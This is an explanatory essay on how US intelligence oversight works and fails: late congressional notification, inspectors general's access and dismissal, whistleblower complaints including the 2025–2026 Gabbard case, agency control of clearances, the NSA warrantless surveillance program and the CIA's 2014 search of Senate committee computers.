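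How the known cases came out suggests that others could have stayed hidden. The Senate committee learned the facts about the mining by asking further questions, a foreign magazine exposed the arms sales, and Panetta, the new CIA director, chose to disclose the 2009 program. If he had ended it quietly, Congress might still not know about it. At a confirmation hearing before the mining, Moynihan had warned the CIA's incoming deputy director that "we cannot know what we are not told".

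Even restricted notices are poorly documented. The Congressional Research Service wrote in 2013 that it was unclear whether presidents had reserved the Gang of Eight procedure for the highly sensitive operations Congress had in mind, and whether presidents who gave no advance notice had told the committees later. A rate of failed notices would also be a poor measure of harm, since it would count the Iran arms sales and a late notice about a minor program as one failure each.

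### The case for withholding notice

The usual justification is that members of Congress leak, and sometimes the worry is reasonable. Most committee members reportedly understood why President Jimmy Carter had kept the 1980 hostage rescue attempt from them. The lives of the rescuers and hostages depended on surprise. The 2009 case also gives the argument some support, because within weeks of Panetta's closed briefings, newspapers were quoting people familiar with what he had said. But he had already ended the program, and the Los Angeles Times's sources, who would not describe it, revealed more about the concealment than about the operation.

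Fear of leaks is a weak justification for withholding notice in the other cases. The day after officials presented the new Nicaragua finding to the Senate committee in 1983, The New York Times quoted an administration official on what it meant. A news story kept in the CIA's files, *White House: Dem Reps Undermined Nic Mission*, reports that White House officials in 1984 blamed members of Congress for jeopardizing the campaign but acknowledged that the press had reported the mining as early as January. The Iran finding provided for working through foreign intelligence services, other countries and private parties, so a number of foreigners knew about the operation when the chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee did not. Fear of leaks is at most a reason to tell eight members of Congress instead of the full committees, and Reagan told none of the eight in 1986, although he had that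 option.

Presidents also say they sometimes have to act too quickly to consult anyone. The need for speed can excuse a delay of hours or perhaps days, but not one of months or eight years. Sporkin rewrote the Iran finding two weeks before Reagan signed it, and the administration didn't tell Congress for months afterwards. Rubio's calls before the 2026 strikes on Iran also show that officials can brief congressional leaders shortly before an attack if they want to.

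The President's constitutional claim explains few of the known cases, although Congress conceded in 1991 that it could not rule the claim out. Reagan's finding cited the notification law itself. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, neither side in the harbor mining dispute relied on the law's reference to constitutional powers or on the Gang of Eight exception. The CIA instead claimed to have complied with the law. When the White House threatened to veto wider briefings in 2009, it appealed to "a long tradition spanning decades" of cooperation between the branches. The Federation of American Scientists (2009) pointed out that the restricted procedure dated only from 1980.

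In most of these disputes, officials said that the program was too undeveloped to report, that the lapse was inadvertent, or that one sentence of notice had been enough, rather than openly claiming a right to keep the secret. Bill Leonard, a former director of the Information Security Oversight Office, laid much of the blame on Congress. He argued that Congress had created a loophole that could cover almost any program by requiring notice only with "due regard" for sensitive secrets.

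## How do inspectors general get into classified programs, and what stops them?

Inspectors general get into classified programs because federal law entitles them to their agencies' records. But some agency heads can halt an inquiry on national security grounds. Inspectors general also cannot subpoena a government office, and the President can dismiss the most senior of them.

### Appointment, removal and reporting

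Congress created most inspector general offices through the Inspector General Act of 1978, which covers the Pentagon, the Justice Department and most other large agencies. Congress gave the CIA a statutory inspector general in 1989, after the Iran-Contra affair. In 2010 it added one for the whole intelligence community, now 18 agencies and offices coordinated by the Director of National Intelligence.

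The U.S. Code's *Inspector General of the Intelligence Community* sets the terms of the post, which was created in 2010. The President nominates the inspector general and the Senate confirms them. The President must choose without regard to political affiliation, on the basis of integrity, experience in intelligence or national security, and ability in a field such as law, accounting or investigation. The inspector general works under the general supervision of the Director of National Intelligence, but only the President can fire them. The President must first give the intelligence committees 30 days' written notice with "detailed and case-specific reasons", though the law does not limit what those reasons may be. The U.S. Code has nearly identical terms for the CIA's inspector general.

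Inspectors general report to both the agency head and Congress, usually in that order. The intelligence community's inspector general sends the Director a report twice a year, and the Director has 30 days to pass it to the congressional committees with any comments. The deadline is seven days for a report of a particularly serious problem. In a few situations the inspector general must go straight to the committees, for example when an inquiry focuses on a senior official, or when the office still cannot get important documents after trying every other option. The inspector general must also certify in each half-yearly report whether the office had full and direct access to the information it needed, so Congress should learn of a refusal even if the agency would prefer to keep it quiet.

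### What they may see

The CIA's inspector general has direct access to all records related to the agency's programs and may question any employee or contractor whose testimony is needed for the work. The intelligence community's inspector general has similar rights across all 18 agencies. That office may also enter any place an agency occupies, after giving reasonable notice and coordinating with the agency's own inspector general.

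Under the 2010 statute, an official also can't deny the inspector general access to material just because it is highly classified or restricted to a compartment's access list. But the statute rules out secrecy as a reason only "in and of itself", so an official may still be able to refuse for a second reason, such as a claim of legal privilege. The clause covers only documents and similar material, and the CIA's statute has no equivalent.

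Officials can also keep an inspector general unaware of a program. The White House kept the NSA's inspector general out of the warrantless surveillance program until it had been running for months. But an inspector general who has access can reach conclusions that embarrass the agency. In 2014, the CIA's inspector general found that agency employees had improperly gained access to computers used by Senate investigators.

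An inspector general has few ways to overcome a refusal to cooperate. Both intelligence statutes let inspectors general subpoena documents from outsiders, such as contractors, but require them to use "procedures other than by subpoenas" with government agencies. The agency head can discipline or dismiss an employee who does not cooperate, but that does not help if the employee is doing what the agency head wants.

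### The power to halt an inquiry

The CIA Director could forbid the agency's inspector general to audit the secretly funded newspaper described earlier, or stop an audit already under way, if the Director determined that this was necessary to protect "vital national security interests of the United States". Within seven days the Director must send the intelligence committees a statement of reasons. The Director must also tell the inspector general about the statement, and provide a copy if that would not endanger sources and methods. The inspector general may send the committees comments on it. The Director of National Intelligence has the same power over the intelligence community's inspector general, and the Inspector General Act gives comparable powers to the heads of a few departments, including Defense and Justice.

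This arrangement has some merit. An inquiry might occasionally do real damage, so the agency head can stop one, but must take personal responsibility and explain the decision to people outside the agency. The committees cannot overrule the decision, although they can hold hearings or try to cut the program's budget. The notice requirement applies only to a formal prohibition, so an agency head can stall an audit without alerting Congress by letting the staff answer slowly.

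### The dispute over "all records"

The Inspector General Act also provided for access to "all records" available to the agency, and for three decades most people read that phrase literally. In 2010 the FBI began withholding some material from the Justice Department's inspector general while its lawyers decided whether other laws allowed the FBI to share it. The dispute concerned grand jury testimony, wiretap intercepts and consumer credit information, each covered by its own confidentiality law.

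In July 2015 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, whose opinions the executive branch treats as binding, sided largely with the FBI. It reasoned that a general phrase like "all records" did not override specific limits Congress had placed on sensitive material. The department could still give its inspector general the material in many circumstances, but not all. For example, it could do so when an inquiry would help supervise criminal investigators.

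The opinion had a respectable legal basis, since courts often read a specific law as an exception to a general one. But it meant that the department's lawyers had to decide whether an inquiry qualified before the inspector general could read the file. Michael Horowitz, the inspector general at the time, objected that this undermined his office's independence. Inspectors general elsewhere worried that their own agencies would cite other confidentiality laws.

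Congress reversed the opinion 17 months later, in December 2016, with the Inspector General Empowerment Act, restoring access that many members thought they had granted in 1978. Inspectors general under the 1978 act now have access despite any other law, unless a provision passed by Congress expressly mentions them and expressly limits their access. An agency can no longer infer an exception from a law on another subject. The powers to halt an inquiry survived because the laws that grant them do mention inspectors general.

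### The channel for urgent concerns

Inspectors general also control the main lawful route for an intelligence employee to take a classified complaint to Congress. The employee must report an "urgent concern", which can be a serious abuse or violation of law in an intelligence activity, a false statement to Congress, or retaliation for an earlier report. A disagreement about policy does not qualify. The complaint goes to a different inspector general depending on where the employee works. Under the U.S. Code (2021), for example, some complaints go to the Justice Department's inspector general and others to the inspector general of the CIA or of the intelligence community.

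The inspector general has 14 days to review the complaint. If the inspector general finds it credible and sends it to the Director of National Intelligence, the Director must forward it to the intelligence committees within seven days. If the inspector general does not find it credible, the employee may still take it to the committees, but must first give notice and then get and follow the Director's instructions for doing so securely. The statute sets no deadline for those instructions. It also bars courts from reviewing actions that the Director or the inspector general takes under the procedure.

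The procedure suits complaints about junior officials or distant agencies, but it works much less well for complaints about the Director or the President, because the Director handles the complaint on its way to Congress. At the CIA, a Director with a conflict of interest must send the complaint back so that it can go to the Director of National Intelligence instead, but the CIA Director decides whether there is a conflict.

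### The Ukraine complaint of 2019

In August 2019 an intelligence employee complained that President Donald Trump had used his office to solicit Ukraine's interference in the 2020 election, partly in a phone call with the Ukrainian president. Michael Atkinson, the intelligence community's inspector general and a Trump appointee, found the complaint urgent and apparently credible. He sent it to Joseph Maguire, the acting Director of National Intelligence, who had seven days to forward it.

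Maguire asked the Office of Legal Counsel whether he had to send the complaint to Congress. In September the office concluded that he did not. It reasoned that the President's call with a foreign leader was not an intelligence activity under the Director's authority and so could not be an urgent concern. That was a plausible reading of the definition of "urgent concern" as it then stood, but it also let the executive branch overrule the inspector general on whether Congress should see a complaint about its own head.

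Atkinson told the committees in a letter that a complaint existed, but he did not give them its contents. Without the letter, they would have had nothing to demand. The House committee could now subpoena the complaint and argue about it in public, and the administration handed it over before the end of the month. The complaint led to Trump's first impeachment.

Congress rewrote the definition of an urgent concern in 2022. According to the amendment notes in the U.S. Code, it replaced the requirement that the activity fall within the Director's responsibility with a broader test that covers intelligence activities across the federal government. It also gave the inspector general "sole authority" within the executive branch to determine what counts as an urgent concern. The Office of Legal Counsel would now find it hard to repeat its 2019 argument. But Congress left the Director in charge of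 the security instructions, and that control became the obstacle in 2025.

### Dismissals

Trump dismissed Atkinson in April 2020. He gave Congress the required 30 days' notice but put Atkinson on leave immediately, so the notice period did not keep him at work. In 2022 Congress barred presidents from putting an inspector general on leave during the 30 days before a removal takes effect, unless the president finds that the person's presence in the workplace poses one of several specified threats. Congress also began requiring presidents to give detailed reasons for a removal.

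On January 24, 2025, four days into his second term, Trump dismissed about seventeen inspectors general by email, with immediate effect. One was the Pentagon's inspector general, whose office can examine some of the most secret programs in the government. Trump had given Congress neither the notice nor the reasons that the law requires. Eight of the dismissed officials sued, and in September 2025 Ana Reyes, a federal judge in Washington, ruled that Trump had broken the law. She did not reinstate them, because Trump could have given Congress notice and lawfully dismissed them again 30 days later.

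The ruling leaves the 30-day notice rule in force but shows that it gives an individual inspector general little protection. The notice period would give Congress time to object and the inspector general time to finish a report, but a court is unlikely to reinstate an inspector general who was fired without it. Even if an agency honors every access right, the President can replace the inspector general who would have used those rights.

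By October 2025, concern had spread beyond the dismissals to actions by Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and White House budget director Russell Vought. Good-government groups and lawmakers from both parties feared these actions would discourage whistleblowers and weaken watchdog offices, according to *Hegseth, Vought actions heighten fears about inspector-general independence* (Newhouse, 2025). By August 2026, canceled reports, deleted pages and mass firings had reduced oversight of the government, according to *From Watchdogs to ‘Lapdogs’* (Katz and Alms, 2026).

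### The complaint about Director Gabbard

In May 2025 an intelligence employee completed a complaint about Tulsi Gabbard, then the Director of National Intelligence. It alleged that someone had restricted the distribution of a highly classified intelligence report for political purposes, and that an agency's legal office had failed to report a potential crime to the Justice Department, also for political reasons. Gabbard denied wrongdoing. News organizations citing anonymous sources said the report concerned an intercepted call in which two foreign nationals mentioned someone close to Trump, but the Associated Press could not immediately confirm this (*Gabbard’s office warns attorney against sharing classified complaint with Congress*, 2026).

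Tamara Johnson, a career official serving as acting inspector general, finished her review on June 4, on the fourteenth day. She found that the allegations would amount to an urgent concern if true, but she could not determine whether they were credible. Five days later, after receiving new evidence, she concluded in a second memo that the first allegation did not appear credible and that she still could not assess the second. Neither conclusion took away the employee's right to go to Congress. The employee's lawyers wrote in Whistleblower Aid's *Response to February 7, 2026 Correspondence Received February 9, 2026* (2026) that nobody had told them about the second memo until February 2026. The statute requires the inspector general to notify a complainant of each action within three days.

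The employee had asked for security instructions on June 6, 2025. Johnson's office passed on the request that day and then asked Gabbard's lawyers about it at least once a month. Christopher Fox, who took over as inspector general in October, later gave Congress a chronology, which CBS News' *Intelligence watchdog shares whistleblower complaint involving Gabbard with Congress after monthslong delay* (2026) summarizes. Fox attributed the delay to complicated classification questions, staff turnover, a 43-day government shutdown, and the need to clear Gabbard's own lawyers to read the complaint. Her general counsel, Jack Dever, could not see it until December 1. Gabbard said on December 4 that nobody had told her anyone was waiting for her instructions. The White House Counsel then considered whether to claim executive privilege, the President's asserted right to keep certain communications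 confidential. Gabbard approved delivery on January 30, 2026.

Some of these reasons are believable. Fox called the underlying report the most sensitive his office had ever received in an urgent concern complaint. But the shutdown began in October, so it cannot explain the delay from June to September. The agency also took six months to clear its own general counsel to see the file, which means it did not treat the matter as urgent. Dever blamed the complainant for putting highly classified intelligence in the intake form. The lawyers replied that the original complaint was one page and contained no compartmented information, and that investigators had asked for the classified evidence later.

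Fox hand-delivered the complaint to Congress on February 2. Members of the Gang of Eight and some staff could read it but had to give it back. The Associated Press' *Complaint accuses Gabbard of playing politics with intelligence, which spy agency rejects* (2026) quotes Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate committee, as saying that it had taken the eight "six months of negotiation" to get that access. The statute refers to the intelligence committees, not the Gang of Eight, so the complaint was delayed and then shown to a narrower group than the statute names.

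When members asked for the intelligence report behind the complaint, Gabbard's office said it could not provide an unredacted copy because of an assertion of executive privilege. In a February 24 letter (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026), Warner and Representative Jim Himes, his counterpart on the House committee, called the privilege claim unprecedented for an intelligence report and asked whether the President himself had made it. They wrote that the complaint they had read was heavily redacted and that the employee still had no instructions for approaching the committees.

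Dever said that his office had met its obligations and that the employee could tell Congress only that the complaint existed. He warned that the employee or the lawyers could face criminal charges if they revealed classified information in a briefing. The lawyers have the better reading of the law, which gives an employee separate rights to disclose that a complaint exists and to submit the complaint itself. But Dever was right that the law sets no deadline for the instructions. The lawyers threatened to sue for the instructions, but they would have to persuade a court that the bar on judicial review doesn't cover a failure to act.

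The complaint may have been weak. Fox wrote that he would probably not have classed it as urgent. Representative Rick Crawford, the Republican chairman of the House committee, read it and agreed that it was not credible. Himes told CNN that he had "ongoing concerns about both the contents and the delay" (Bertrand 2026, *Whistleblower complaint centers on sharing of classified intelligence*). But the law lets employees take complaints to Congress even when an inspector general has not found them credible, so that the committees can judge for themselves. If this complaint was baseless, the committees could have found that out in the summer of 2025.

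The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* describes a provision that would make inspectors general, instead of the Director, give whistleblowers their security instructions, and would require them to do so within seven days. The Director could no longer delay the process by withholding instructions, but the provision would not settle whether the committees may see the underlying intelligence.

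### What Fox told Congress

Fox asked Congress for much broader changes on June 24, 2026. His written statement for a closed hearing of the House committee, *Statement for the Record* (Fox, 2026), described the lack of meaningful, independent oversight as one of the most significant national security risks facing the country. He wrote that his office has a legal right to records, but that the agencies control their own systems, staff and files, and that his investigators routinely meet "delay, deter, deny" tactics. He called the access law "merely ornamental" without enforcement.

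He described three investigations that had dragged on:

- In February 2023 the office learned that an intelligence employee had bought illegal firearm components from a Chinese company. It waited 19 months for the Justice Department to decline to prosecute, while the employee kept both job and clearance.
- In June 2021 a contractor searched the security files of 159 people without authorization. Investigators waited 16 months to coordinate with the FBI before they could interview the contractor, whose removal took another 15 months.
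- In March 2021 the office began investigating a former senior official suspected of influencing contracts worth tens of millions of dollars. It first interviewed the official in December 2024.

These cases support Fox's request for criminal investigators with law enforcement powers. He wrote that 25 other inspectors general already have them, and a proposed Intelligence Community Inspector General Parity Act would provide them. The cases are weaker evidence about access to secrets, because in all three the investigators were waiting mainly on the Justice Department or the FBI, and Fox did not claim that an agency had used a compartment to keep them out.

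In a fourth, more relevant example, Fox received an urgent concern complaint in January 2026 about an intelligence agency that was investigating employees of the Director's office. He did not name the agency. He asked several parts of it, including its inspector general, for their records. When one of his investigators asked that inspector general's office about any reviews of the matter, the office replied that it was unaware of any "responsive documents", although it had begun its own review eight days earlier. On the fourteenth day Fox had to decide without being confident that he had the evidence he needed. The agency has not given its side in public, and the reply may have been careless rather than deceptive. Either way, the deadline prevents an inspector general from delaying action on a complaint, but an agency can also benefit from it by withholding evidence for two weeks.

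Fox's office received 52 urgent concern complaints in five fiscal years, and he reported finding systemic delays in how it had handled them. The office is also short of staff. It is responsible for 18 intelligence agencies and offices and more than 40 federal coordination offices. In the latest six-month period, it completed 11 investigations and received 1,177 new hotline contacts.

There are reasons to be cautious about Fox as a witness. Trump nominated him, he had been an aide to Gabbard, and the Senate confirmed him 51 to 47 along party lines. Concerns about the office's independence began earlier, in May 2025, when Gabbard placed her adviser Dennis Kirk in the office while he still reported to her. Representative Stephen Lynch, a Democrat, wrote to Johnson that this raised "troubling questions". Gabbard's press secretary replied that Kirk had found "overwhelming and intentional politicization"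 by Johnson's team.

Fox did deliver a complaint about his former boss because he felt bound by Johnson's determination, though he would probably have rejected the complaint himself. But his June statement does not mention the months his office spent waiting for Gabbard's instructions. His most detailed example of obstruction presents the Director's staff as the victims. He also suggested that passive inspectors general had left gaps that led to the creation of bodies such as the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting project.

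He wants explicit power to inspect every system regardless of classification, compartment or political sensitivity, so that his office could look for records itself instead of asking an agency to find them. He also wants criminal investigators, who would help with suspects who have left the government and cannot now be made to testify. Neither change would necessarily restrain a Director who formally halts an inquiry, and neither would stop a President from dismissing the inspector general.

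## What happens when the overseen agency decides who is cleared?

An agency that controls clearances can respect an overseer's legal right to information and still limit what the overseer can do with it. For instance, it may brief a committee chairman but exclude the lawyer who could tell him whether the program is legal. A missing clearance can also hold up an agency's own officials. Congress waited for the complaint about Tulsi Gabbard partly because her general counsel lacked the clearance to read it.

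The agency, or the White House above it, usually controls several parts of an overseer's access. It controls the clearances that the overseer's staff need and decides which staff to read into a compartment. It can brief two members of a committee instead of all of them. It can keep documents in its own building instead of sending copies, and choose the room, the computers and the rules on taking notes. Any of these choices can have a genuine security reason, so an overseer will struggle to prove that an agency is using them to avoid scrutiny.

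### The legal basis

To justify this control, officials usually cite the case of Thomas Egan, a laborer who lost his job at a Navy submarine facility in Bremerton, Washington, because the Navy denied him the clearance the job required. He appealed to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals against dismissal. Fed Circuit Blog's *Department of the Navy v. Egan* quotes the legal question, which was whether the board had "authority by statute to review the substance" of a clearance denial. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), Justice Harry Blackmun called this a narrow question, and the majority answered no. It reasoned that a clearance is a prediction about how someone will behave, which the agency responsible for the secrets can make better than an outside board. It added that the President's power over access to national security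 information comes from the Constitution and does not depend on a grant from Congress.

Justice Department officials have since cited *Egan* as authority for an exclusive presidential power over clearances. Louis Fisher of the Law Library of Congress reviewed more than 180 judicial decisions that discuss the case and concluded that people have often misunderstood it (described in Federation of American Scientists, 2009). The dispute was about what one statute allowed one board to review. The majority also wrote that courts are reluctant to intrude "unless Congress specifically has provided otherwise", which leaves room for Congress to legislate. Fisher's narrower reading fits the case better, since nobody in it was trying to oversee the Navy. But the broad reading still matters in practice, because an investigator who fails to get a clearance can rarely persuade a court to examine the reasons.

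Members of Congress may see classified information because they hold elected office. They don't need clearances, so a President has none to revoke, but the executive branch can still limit which members it briefs. Their staff do need clearances. The 1976 resolution that created the Senate Intelligence Committee lets the committee decide on its own employees' clearances in consultation with the head of intelligence. But executive agencies investigate the applicants' backgrounds and control admission to compartments, so a President can keep a senator's lawyer out of a briefing.

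### Who knew about the surveillance program

On October 4, 2001, President George W. Bush authorized the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications, to monitor some international calls and emails without the court order the law normally required. The NSA also collected records of who was contacting whom. Bush renewed the program every 30 to 60 days for more than five years. The New York Times disclosed part of it in December 2005, and in 2008 Congress ordered the watchdogs of the agencies involved to review it. The Inspectors General of the DoJ, DoD, CIA, NSA and Office of the Director of National Intelligence (2009) worked out who had learned of the program and when.

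Michael Hayden, the NSA's director, could clear operational staff at the NSA, the FBI and the CIA himself, and he eventually passed that power to the program's manager. But he needed White House approval to clear the people who could oversee the program: members of Congress, the NSA's inspector general, and judges of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, the secret court that approves such monitoring.

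| Who | When they got access | Time since the program began |
|---|---|---|
| Attorney General John Ashcroft and the NSA's general counsel | October 4, 2001 | Same day |
| The senior member from each party on both intelligence committees | October 25, 2001 | Three weeks |
| Royce Lamberth, the surveillance court's presiding judge | January 31, 2002 | Nearly four months |
| Colleen Kollar-Kotelly, his successor | May 17, 2002 | Seven months |
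| The NSA's inspector general | August 2002 | Ten months |
| Jack Goldsmith, head of the Office of Legal Counsel | Late 2003 | About two years |
| The surveillance court's other judges | January 2006 | More than four years |

The four legislators at the first briefing were Porter Goss and Nancy Pelosi from the House and Bob Graham and Richard Shelby from the Senate. By January 2007, Hayden and his successor had given members of Congress and their staff 49 briefings. Hayden told the inspectors general that the briefings lasted as long as anyone had questions, and that nobody had ever suggested the NSA should stop the program.

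The total of 49 briefings covers more than a year after the newspaper disclosure. According to a memo from Harvard's Belfer Center, the Bush administration cited more than twelve briefings of the Gang of Eight in its defense, so many of the 49 may have come after the program was public. The leaders also could not consult the experts on their staffs, so the fact that nobody asked Hayden to stop is weak evidence that Congress approved.

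The judges could do even less. Ashcroft told Lamberth that he was not asking the surveillance court to approve the program. When Kollar-Kotelly asked about the President's legal authority, the Justice Department wrote her a letter that she could read at the White House but not keep. James Baker, who ran the office that brought surveillance applications to the court, got access only after he noticed "strange, unattributed" language that hinted that the program existed.

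Baker's office then had to keep the program's results from judges who did not know their source. For each application, it sent the NSA a list of the NSA information included and every phone line or account it wanted to monitor, and the NSA marked anything connected to the program. Lamberth required the department to file the marked applications with him alone. This let Baker be honest with one judge without telling the others. The Justice Department's inspector general thought that keeping the program from Baker's staff and the other judges had put the department's relationship with the court at risk.

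The NSA's general counsel said Bush would not allow anyone to brief the agency's inspector general before August 2002. Hayden did not recall the reason, but he thought it would have been inappropriate to bring in the inspector general before operations had settled and while nobody knew how long the program would last. When he later wanted the inspector general involved, he had to "make a case" to the White House. Until the inspector general was briefed, an NSA lawyer did most of the oversight.

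Once the inspector general had access, his office carried out three investigations of specific violations and ten reviews of the program's controls. In 2005 it found that the NSA was still monitoring some phone numbers and internet addresses that analysts had dropped from the target list. It found no intentional misuse. An audit should catch errors like these, and an inspector general could have looked for them from the first month.

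### How a short list affected the legal advice

According to the inspectors general's *Unclassified Report On The President's Surveillance Program*, John Yoo was the only Office of Legal Counsel lawyer who advised on the program from October 2001 until May 2003. His superior, Jay Bybee, never got access. Attorney General John Ashcroft approved the program's form and legality on the day he first heard of it, according to a passage in emptywheel's *Working Thread on Warrantless Wiretapping IG Report*.

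When Yoo left, the White House chose another Justice Department official, Patrick Philbin, to replace him as adviser. Philbin persuaded David Addington, the Vice President's counsel, to clear Goldsmith, who had taken over Bybee's job, for the program. By early 2004 the department had concluded that the law did not support parts of the program and told the President to change them. The White House counsel, Alberto Gonzales, certified the next renewal without the department's agreement. Senior officials at the department and the FBI considered resigning, and the White House then agreed to changes.

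During that dispute, the White House also briefed the congressional leaders. Gonzales later testified that the leaders had agreed the program should continue. Several Democrats who attended denied it, and the two sides had no shared record of the meeting that could settle who was right.

Yoo's analysis lasted more than a year and a half while no colleague in his office could read it, and it did not last long once others could. The legal advice might have changed anyway, since a new lawyer often disagrees with the last one. James Comey, the deputy attorney general in 2004, said the analysis "entailed ignoring an act of Congress, and doing so without full congressional notification", as quoted in *IGs' Report on President Bush's Warrantless Surveillance Program*, from Speaker Pelosi's office.

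The closed list also affected the evidence for each renewal. CIA analysts wrote an assessment of the terrorist threat about every 45 days. At first they had no access to the program and did not know what the assessments were for, according to the inspectors general's *Unclassified Report on the President's Surveillance Program* (2009). The CIA director's chief of staff added a closing paragraph that recommended authorizing the surveillance, using text originally supplied by a senior White House official. If the case for renewal was not compelling enough, CIA lawyers asked the analysts for more threat information. Analysts who knew the purpose might have warned that the evidence did not support renewal.

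Secrecy was easy to justify in the weeks after September 11 because a leak could have led al Qaeda to change how it communicated. That risk was a poor reason to exclude the head of the Office of Legal Counsel or the NSA's inspector general for months or years, because both routinely handled secrets of this kind.

### The ethics inquiry that ended for lack of clearances

In early 2006 the Justice Department's Office of Professional Responsibility, which investigates misconduct by the department's lawyers, began examining how they had approved the surveillance. Its investigators needed access to the program but did not get it, and the office closed the inquiry that spring without answering its question. Gonzales, by then the attorney general, told the Senate in July 2006 that Bush himself had decided to deny them access.

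Bush said he wanted to limit the number of people who knew about the program. But the department had quickly obtained clearances for a large team investigating who had leaked the program to the press. Later in 2006 the White House also agreed to clear investigators working for Glenn Fine, the department's inspector general. Those decisions make it hard to believe that clearing a few ethics lawyers would have let too many people know. Refusing to clear them also protected officials who had approved the program, including Gonzales.

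The office reopened its inquiry in November 2007, after Michael Mukasey became attorney general and Bush granted its investigators clearance. It had not finished when the inspectors general reported in July 2009. They conducted about 200 interviews, but Yoo, Ashcroft, Addington, former CIA director George Tenet and former White House chief of staff Andrew Card declined to be interviewed or did not reply. The NSA's inspector general asked the White House for records of meetings about the program and had received no response by the time of publication. The public initially got only a short summary. The government released a partly declassified version of the full report in 2015 because of a New York Times lawsuit, as the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *DOJ OIG Announces the Release of a Partially Declassified Version* explains.

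### What the Senate knew about CIA interrogations

The CIA similarly limited how many people it briefed on its interrogation program. According to the published summary of the Senate Intelligence Committee's 2014 study, the agency first told the committee's chairman and vice chairman about its "enhanced" interrogation techniques in September 2002, after it had already used them. When Graham, then the chairman, asked for more information, the CIA did not provide it, and its officials noted in internal emails that he would soon leave the committee.

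The other members did not get a briefing until September 6, 2006, the day Bush publicly acknowledged the program. By then, 117 of the 119 known detainees had entered CIA custody. In its response to the study, the CIA conceded that some of its statements about the program had been inaccurate but denied systematically misleading Congress.

In November 2005, CIA officers destroyed 92 videotapes that showed the interrogation or detention of two prisoners. When The New York Times revealed this in December 2007, Hayden, by then the CIA's director, told the committee that written cables described the same sessions and offered to let its staff read them. The staff reported in early 2009 that the treatment had been much harsher than the CIA had described. That March, the committee voted 14 to 1 to investigate the whole program. Without the tapes, it had to rely on the agency's written records.

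### The reading room

The committee wanted those records unredacted, including the names of CIA officers and the locations of secret prisons, and was ready to issue a subpoena. The CIA agreed to provide them if Senate staff did all their work in a CIA building, on a CIA computer system. The committee avoided a long court fight and got access to millions of documents, but its staff had to keep their notes, emails and drafts on equipment that belonged to the agency they were investigating.

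The CIA and the committee appear never to have signed an agreement on who could look at what. The CIA's *Final Report of the Rendition, Detention, and Interrogation Network Agency Accountability Board* (2014) reproduces much of their correspondence. On June 2, 2009, the committee's leaders asked for a drive that only the committee could use. Under their proposal, CIA computer technicians could have access but could not copy or share anything from it without the committee's permission. Leon Panetta, then the CIA's director, replied two days later that CIA staff would also need access for tasks such as loading documents. On June 12 he wrote that the staffs had reached an agreement, but neither the inspector general nor the accountability board could find a signed copy.

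The CIA also kept the documents in a common database rather than build the separate network that the two sides had discussed. It used access settings to control which documents Senate staff could open, and let its own technicians see everything. Its security staff monitored the Senate's side as they would any other CIA system. Whenever Senate staff logged in, they had to click past a standard warning that they had "no expectation of privacy".

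In May 2010 the CIA removed 926 documents from the Senate's side without asking. It said it had put them there by mistake before checking whether the President might claim executive privilege over them. A Senate staff member objected that the committee already had the documents and that the CIA had no right to search or alter the Senate's side. The White House reviewed the documents, and the CIA returned most but withheld those it considered privileged. Senator Dianne Feinstein, the committee's chairman, complained to the White House, which agreed that the CIA should have given notice and that such removals should not happen again. But nobody wrote down what the CIA could do if it suspected a security breach.

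### The search of January 2014

The next dispute was over the Panetta Review, a set of summaries that CIA employees had prepared for Panetta as they went through the documents. The CIA considered the summaries privileged and outside the agreed scope of the Senate's inquiry. Feinstein said her staff had found them with the search tool the CIA provided, and that they supported criticisms the CIA was officially disputing. According to the CIA, Senate staff had opened at least 166 of these files and had begun printing and sharing them in November 2010. The search tool had a flaw that exposed protected documents, and the CIA did not fix it until April 2013.

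In November 2013 the Senate asked for a copy of the review. CIA lawyers suspected that its staff already had one, partly because a draft of the Senate study contained very similar wording. The CIA then investigated in three stages:

- On about January 9 and 10, 2014, CIA lawyers had technicians search the whole network for the summaries by file name. They turned up on a drive belonging to the committee's majority staff.
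- From about January 10, the lawyers asked the CIA's counterintelligence staff to determine from monitoring data whether anyone in the Senate team had opened or printed the files. One lawyer warned that this was "not a fishing expedition".
- From January 15, the CIA's Office of Security ran a keyword search of all the majority staff's emails on the network and read some of them. Its report reproduced five, all by the same staff member.

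CIA director John Brennan had ordered a halt on the evening of January 14, before the third stage began. The CIA Office of Inspector General's one-page public *Summary of Report* (2014) says the Office of Security was unaware of his order. According to the accountability board, however, the official in charge thought the order applied only to a joint investigation that Brennan had proposed to the Senate. The CIA Office of Inspector General's *Report of Investigation Agency Access to the SSCI Shared Drive on RDINet* (2014), which the CIA released in 2023, adds that the Office of Security asked Brennan's staff to approve an investigation without the Senate and went ahead before getting an answer. The summary made the incident look more like a simple failure to pass on a message.

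On February 7 the CIA's acting general counsel reported the Senate staff to the Justice Department for possible crimes. The staff, who had begun by investigating the CIA's treatment of prisoners, now risked prosecution themselves. The CIA's inspector general later found that the referral was based on inaccurate information.

### The inspector general and the accountability board

The inspector general, David Buckley, finished his report on July 18, 2014. He found that two CIA lawyers and three technicians had improperly accessed the Senate's drives or caused others to do so, and that the technicians had not been candid in their first interviews. He acknowledged that no agreement had been signed, but concluded from the 2009 letters that both sides understood that no one at the CIA could access the drives except technicians doing routine maintenance. The Justice Department declined to open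 a criminal investigation of either side.

The CIA had denied spying on the committee's staff, but Brennan now apologized to Feinstein, according to Unredacted's *CIA IG Report Shows Agency Spied on Senate Staff After All* (2014). In a letter quoted in VICE News' *The Google Search That Made the CIA Spy on the US Senate*, he wrote that the investigation had found support for her concern about improper access. He then asked an accountability board to decide whether the five employees deserved punishment. Evan Bayh, a former Democratic senator, chaired the board, and three of its five members were CIA officers.

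The board recommended no discipline and disagreed with Buckley on almost every point. It found that no common understanding existed to violate, because the two sides had left disputes to be settled case by case. CIA staff had often searched the Senate's side for CIA documents, sometimes because Senate staff asked them to, as in January 2011, when a Senate staff member wanted help finding missing cables. The board accepted that reading the five emails was inappropriate, but it blamed poor communication and said none of the emails was substantive. It also criticized Buckley's office for keeping incomplete records of its interviews.

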